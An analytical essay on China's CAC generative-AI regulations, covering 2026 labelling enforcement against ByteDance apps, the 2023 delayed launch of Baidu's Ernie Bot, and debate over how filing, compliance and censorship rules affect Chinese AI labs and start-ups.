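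In late April the CAC summoned the operators of three ByteDance products, the video editor CapCut, the virtual-character app Catbox and Dreamina, according to Jiang's *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (2026). Its actions included orders to fix the problems, warnings and penalties for the individuals responsible, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) lists the Cybersecurity Law and the Interim Measures among the rules the companies breached, which is consistent with the Labelling Measures having no penalties of their own.

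A much broader campaign against AI misuse also began that April. The CAC reported its results in two phases, the first covered by *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne* (2026) and the second by Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026):

| | First phase, reported in July | Second phase, reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Unfiled models, weak security reviews and filters, data poisoning, faulty labels | False information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors |
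| Items removed | More than 6 million | More than 5.61 million |
| Accounts penalised | More than 26,000 | More than 49,000 |
| Products or sites | More than 14,000 AI products removed | Action against more than 2,400 websites and apps |

These totals measure how much the authorities and platforms removed or punished, for many different reasons. The 5.61 million items could include defamatory fakes that were correctly labelled, and might leave out harmless videos that had no label. Faulty labelling was only one target of the first phase and was not among the main targets of the second. The totals also rise when officials search harder, even if people break the rules no more often than before.

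Measuring how much content is correctly labelled would require taking a random sample of posts, establishing which were made with AI, and counting both missed items and false alarms. The CAC has published no such test, and GB 45438-2025 sets no accuracy requirement for platforms' detection. A ChinaTalk researcher found many unlabelled AI videos on the social app Rednote in February 2026, and Qian found more there and on WeChat in early June, after the campaign had started. These findings show that unlabelled videos remain, but not how common they are. False alarms are harder to count, but Qian reports that platforms flag human artists' work as possible AI so often that some artists now livestream themselves drawing to prove the work is theirs.

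Yu also cites a survey from one month after the rules took effect, in which 76.4% of respondents had noticed more labels and 60% thought the labels helped them recognise AI content. The survey came from the secretariat of the committee that issues the technical guidance on labelling. Respondents could not report AI content that they had mistaken for real.

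## How the rules affect Chinese labs

Peng is not known to have concluded whether the CAC's rules slow Chinese labs, favour large companies or matter little compared with chips, talent and money. He has written a good deal about why particular companies get ahead, and some of that is relevant here.

On 20 January 2025 Peng presented the view of MiniMax's chief executive that more users do not necessarily lead to better AI models. MiniMax is a Chinese start-up. Three days later he wrote that DeepSeek and Moonshot were closing the gap with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. On 2 February he discussed the controversy over whether DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's outputs, and introduced Qwen2.5-Max as Alibaba's most powerful model. On 27 February he described how DeepSeek, then 20 months old, had reached 100 million downloads and forced China's technology giants to rethink. On 3 June he called AI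 a battle that ByteDance had to win. Fortune, in an article on ByteDance's prospects without TikTok's American business, quotes him as saying that no other Chinese company has succeeded with AI among both consumers and businesses. StratNews Global reports second-hand a remark he made in 2026 about public anxiety over AI.

None of these remarks is about the CAC, but Peng may still think regulation is important. Someone who writes about products has little reason to mention a filing that went through without trouble.

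### Two arguments about the cost

ChinaTalk's pseudonymous contributor Bit Wise sums up the wider debate as whether regulators are putting "AI in chains" or giving it a "helping hand". *A Red Flag*, a note by two law professors in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, argues that the rules hold AI back. It starts from the premise that political caution governs how China handles generative AI. It then argues that the Interim Measures turn this caution into outcome-based liability, so that a provider answers for what its model generates, however careful it has been. The conclusion that this slows development also requires that no developer can guarantee every output of a language model, which makes some liability unavoidable, and that a company facing such liability must delay, restrict or drop products it would otherwise have launched.

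The premise about liability has since weakened for civil suits, where the Supreme People's Court now looks for fault. Yablonskaya describes an official commentary on the court's opinion, which adds that the more autonomous a system is, the more care its developers and providers owe relative to its users. But the CAC doesn't need to win a civil suit, and chatbot companies always had more reason to worry about the regulator than about the courts.

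Angela Huyue Zhang, the legal scholar who reported that many companies merely register their assessments, argues that the state is giving the industry a helping hand because it wants the industry to grow. In her account, the leadership also uses legislation to signal its priorities to companies and local officials, and it used the Interim Measures to signal that it wanted growth. Officials then enforce the rules leniently, which places little burden on companies but also gives the public little protection. She expects this to give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones, and warns that regulators may react too late to prevent accidents.

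The timing of the Measures supports her view. They came out a day after Premier Li Qiang gave the big technology companies what Jia and Wang called a "booster shot", and after the state's economic planner had endorsed some of those companies' projects. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise found that China put the economy first after ChatGPT appeared. It also found that DeepSeek's success in early 2025 gave the leadership new confidence, and that promises to create and improve AI laws followed. By September 2026, a report covered in China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) described policy as moving from a focus "solely on technological development" to application and regulation together. "Solely" seems inconsistent with the 2023 rules, but the report describes the same move toward regulation that Carnegie found.

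So the CAC may have been more lenient in 2023 and 2024 than in 2026, when it removed thousands of AI products and summoned ByteDance over labels. Zhang's defenders could reply that the penalties in the ByteDance case would hardly stop a lab from training its next model. That seems right for the largest companies, but less so for the makers of the products the CAC removed.

The two arguments are also more compatible than their slogans. A company may hold a product back because of a power that officials rarely use, and enforcement would then look lenient because companies were cautious. Peng has taken neither side in any known post. The early history of Ernie Bot gives some idea of how much companies lost by being cautious.

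### Ernie Bot from March to December 2023

Baidu had been working on Wenxin, the model behind its chatbot Ernie Bot, since 2019. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, presented the chatbot in Beijing on 16 March 2023, and the company's shares fell sharply. Fortune (2023) reported that Li showed it writing a newsletter and a poem but gave no live demonstration. Only people with an invitation could try Ernie Bot, according to KrASIA's *Baidu's Ernie Bot among eight Chinese LLM products approved for public launch*.

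The CAC published its draft rules 26 days later. Baidu and Alibaba kept launching models but withheld their chatbots from the general public until Beijing had settled the rules and approved the products, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Baidu AI bot gets Chinese regulatory OK* (2023). Meanwhile, Baidu was building Ernie into its search engine and other products. In an earnings call the week before the opening, Li said that the government "has increasingly recognized" Ernie Bot and that he expected this to help with a large-scale release, TechNode reported.

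Ernie Bot opened to everyone on 31 August, 168 days after its debut and 16 days after the Interim Measures took effect. Within 12 hours it was the most downloaded free app in Apple's Chinese store. Reports disagree on how many others were approved that week, and the CAC had yet to publish a list. KrASIA counted eight products, while Chinese media cited by Daily Sabah counted 11 companies, including ByteDance and Tencent. Alibaba told Reuters that it had completed its filings and was waiting for its official launch, so later accounts that put it in the first batch are probably wrong.

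The rules delayed Baidu by at most 168 days at this stage. Some of that time would have passed anyway, because Baidu was unwilling to demonstrate its chatbot live in March and was perhaps not ready to give it to hundreds of millions of people in April. But the companies did hold products back, and the last step in *A Red Flag* depends on that behaviour.

In TechNode's *Baidu opens Ernie Bot to public after regulatory approval* (2023), Li expects feedback from a mass of users to improve the model. If he was right, the invitation-only months slowed the development of both the model and the product. The MiniMax chief executive whose views Peng published thought this reasoning was a mistake carried over from the mobile internet, where more users do tend to make a product better. In his view, Baidu lost customers for a while by waiting, but not much else.

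In mid-October Baidu's Ernie Bot had 45 million users, compared with an estimated 180 million for ChatGPT, according to Fortune's *Baidu claims its Ernie AI chatbot is now as good as ChatGPT* (2023). On 28 December Baidu announced that Ernie Bot had reached 100 million users, though TechNode's *China's Baidu announces that 100 million users have used its AI chatbot* (2023) notes that the company did not say how many were active.

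Being cleared in the first group did not give Baidu a lasting advantage. Commentators at the time had expected it to help all the companies in that group for years to come, because being early matters so much in the Chinese internet business. ByteDance's Doubao took the lead among consumers, though ByteDance was also in the first group. DeepSeek is stronger evidence against the commentators' theory. By Peng's figure for its age, it was founded at about the time the CAC issued the Measures, and it reached 100 million downloads a year and a half after Ernie Bot opened.

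### What the number of cleared services shows

After the first group the number of cleared services grew quickly:

| Date | Cleared so far | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| End of August 2023 | 8 or 11 | Products or companies, in press reports |
| January 2024 | More than 40 | Models approved for public use |
| August 2024 | More than 180 | Generative AI services |
| End of March 2025 | 346 | Generative AI services on the CAC's list |

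The January 2024 figure comes from The Decoder's *China's AI boom continues as 40 new models clear regulatory hurdles*, which reports that the latest batch of 14 included models from Xiaomi and the start-up 01.AI. The units differ slightly, but the pace clearly rose, from roughly seven a month in the first six months to more than 20 a month after that. The total has surely grown since March 2025.

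This is good evidence that the CAC did not use model filing to limit the market to a few favourites, but we can learn little from it about how much filing burdens labs. The CAC publishes the services that pass, but no figures for those it refuses, those whose makers give up, or those that nobody submits because the outcome looks too uncertain. The list also doesn't record how long each applicant waited or what it changed in its model to pass. If the CAC cleared 20 services a month, the total would grow at the same rate whether each had waited two weeks or five months.

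### What strong models show

Chinese labs were producing very capable models by late 2026. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, the lead item in Peng's digest of 13 September, has 552 billion parameters but uses only 8 to 16 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). It narrowly beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was the world's largest open model when Chen and Gu (2026) wrote about it in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, for the state-owned *Global Times*. DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion from investors in October, according to Peng's digest that month.

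These results show that a censored industry can build a first-rate model despite the rules. The same labs might still have built one sooner, or with less money, under lighter rules. The results can't rule this out, because no comparable group of Chinese labs has worked without the rules.

The quality of Chinese models doesn't show how much the rules affect the labs, because too many other things influence it. Anthropic said in September that three Chinese labs had put millions of queries through its Claude models to gather training data, an accusation Beijing rejected. If it is true, some of the labs' progress came from a source unrelated to the CAC. Limited access to chips, on the other hand, slows the labs. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, describe limits on computing power as real and Chinese labs as adapting to them. A critic who blames regulation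 for the remaining gap between Chinese and American labs has to separate its effect from that of American export controls, which nobody has done.

### Training, public release and open weights

The rules affect training less than any other stage of a lab's work, since the Interim Measures don't apply to it until the lab offers the model to the public. Three days after the stricter April draft appeared, Irene Zhang (2023) asked in *China's New AI Regulations* whether anyone could enforce it. The CAC later dropped the draft's guarantees about training data.

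In practice, a lab that hopes to launch its model has to prepare its data for the security assessment from the start. Every serious lab already cleans its data for quality, so the extra burden is mainly screening for political content.

The rules delay labs most at public release. The usual wait of two to five months is long in a field where a model can be out of date within a year. But the delay mostly affects a company's first launch, because later generations of a model can run under the same filed name. Companies can therefore improve an established chatbot nearly as fast as they choose. Apple's reported delay in 2025, despite its partnership with Alibaba, suggests that the wait can also depend on more than the quality of the application.

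A lab can probably release open weights, the trained parameters of a model that anyone may download, before the CAC has cleared its chatbot. Publishing weights is not obviously the same as providing a generative service to the mainland public. A company that then puts the model into a Chinese app still has to file or register.

Chinese labs have commercial reasons to prefer open models, which would be enough to explain the preference without this difference. According to an entry in Peng's October digest, the labs "have made open weights central to their international reach". Another entry says that Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, was recommending open source to Europe while Alibaba was trying to distribute its Qwen models globally. Either comment may be the AI agent's wording, and neither mentions regulation.

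### Large firms and start-ups

Much of the work of compliance is the same for companies of any size. A start-up with thirty employees has to write as many test questions and keep as long a list of keywords as Alibaba, which has for many years had a department that removes forbidden content. ChinaTalk's *AI in Chains* therefore expected compliance to be straightforward for big companies and harder for smaller ones.

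Zhipu, a start-up whose chatbot was among those that opened in August 2023, has told investors that it could not be sure regulators would always find it compliant. A failure "may expose us to significant legal, financial and operational consequences", according to a company filing quoted in The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*. Lawyers include a wide range of possible risks in such filings, so the warning is little evidence of how much money Zhipu actually spent. It does confirm that clearance did not end the uncertainty, even for a company that got it early.

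Companies can lighten the burden by buying some of what they need. *The party's AI* (2025), a study by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that the Party has encouraged a market in AI censorship tools, which makes compliance easier and cheaper. Apps that call a filed model also face a lighter registration process, though this ties small companies to their suppliers. The rules thereby send customers to the labs with filed models, and this business may be worth more to those labs than what they spend on compliance.

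DeepSeek's rise is an obvious objection to the idea that the rules protect incumbents, because it shows that a well-funded newcomer can meet the requirements. But a poorer newcomer that looked at them and decided to build something else would not appear in the CAC's figures, so the effect on small firms remains the least certain.

### What the chatbots will discuss

The most visible effect is on content. When the first chatbots opened, Deutsche Welle pointed to the tight control of information on subjects such as the 1989 crackdown around Tiananmen Square. ASPI later tested Chinese models and concluded that their censorship distorts the information people get. Control is not complete, however, as The Decoder mentioned an experiment in early 2024 that got Chinese models to discuss subjects the Party would presumably rather avoid.

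A lab has to train acceptable answers into the model itself, so some of them will remain in the weights when the lab publishes them. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* reports that this has not put off foreign users, and notes that anyone can download and adjust DeepSeek's models for free. According to Peng's September digest, the American company Perplexity reportedly built an agent product on Alibaba's Qwen3.8 rather than on an American model. A business that wants a model to write code may never ask it about 1989, and one that minds the refusals can try to train them out.
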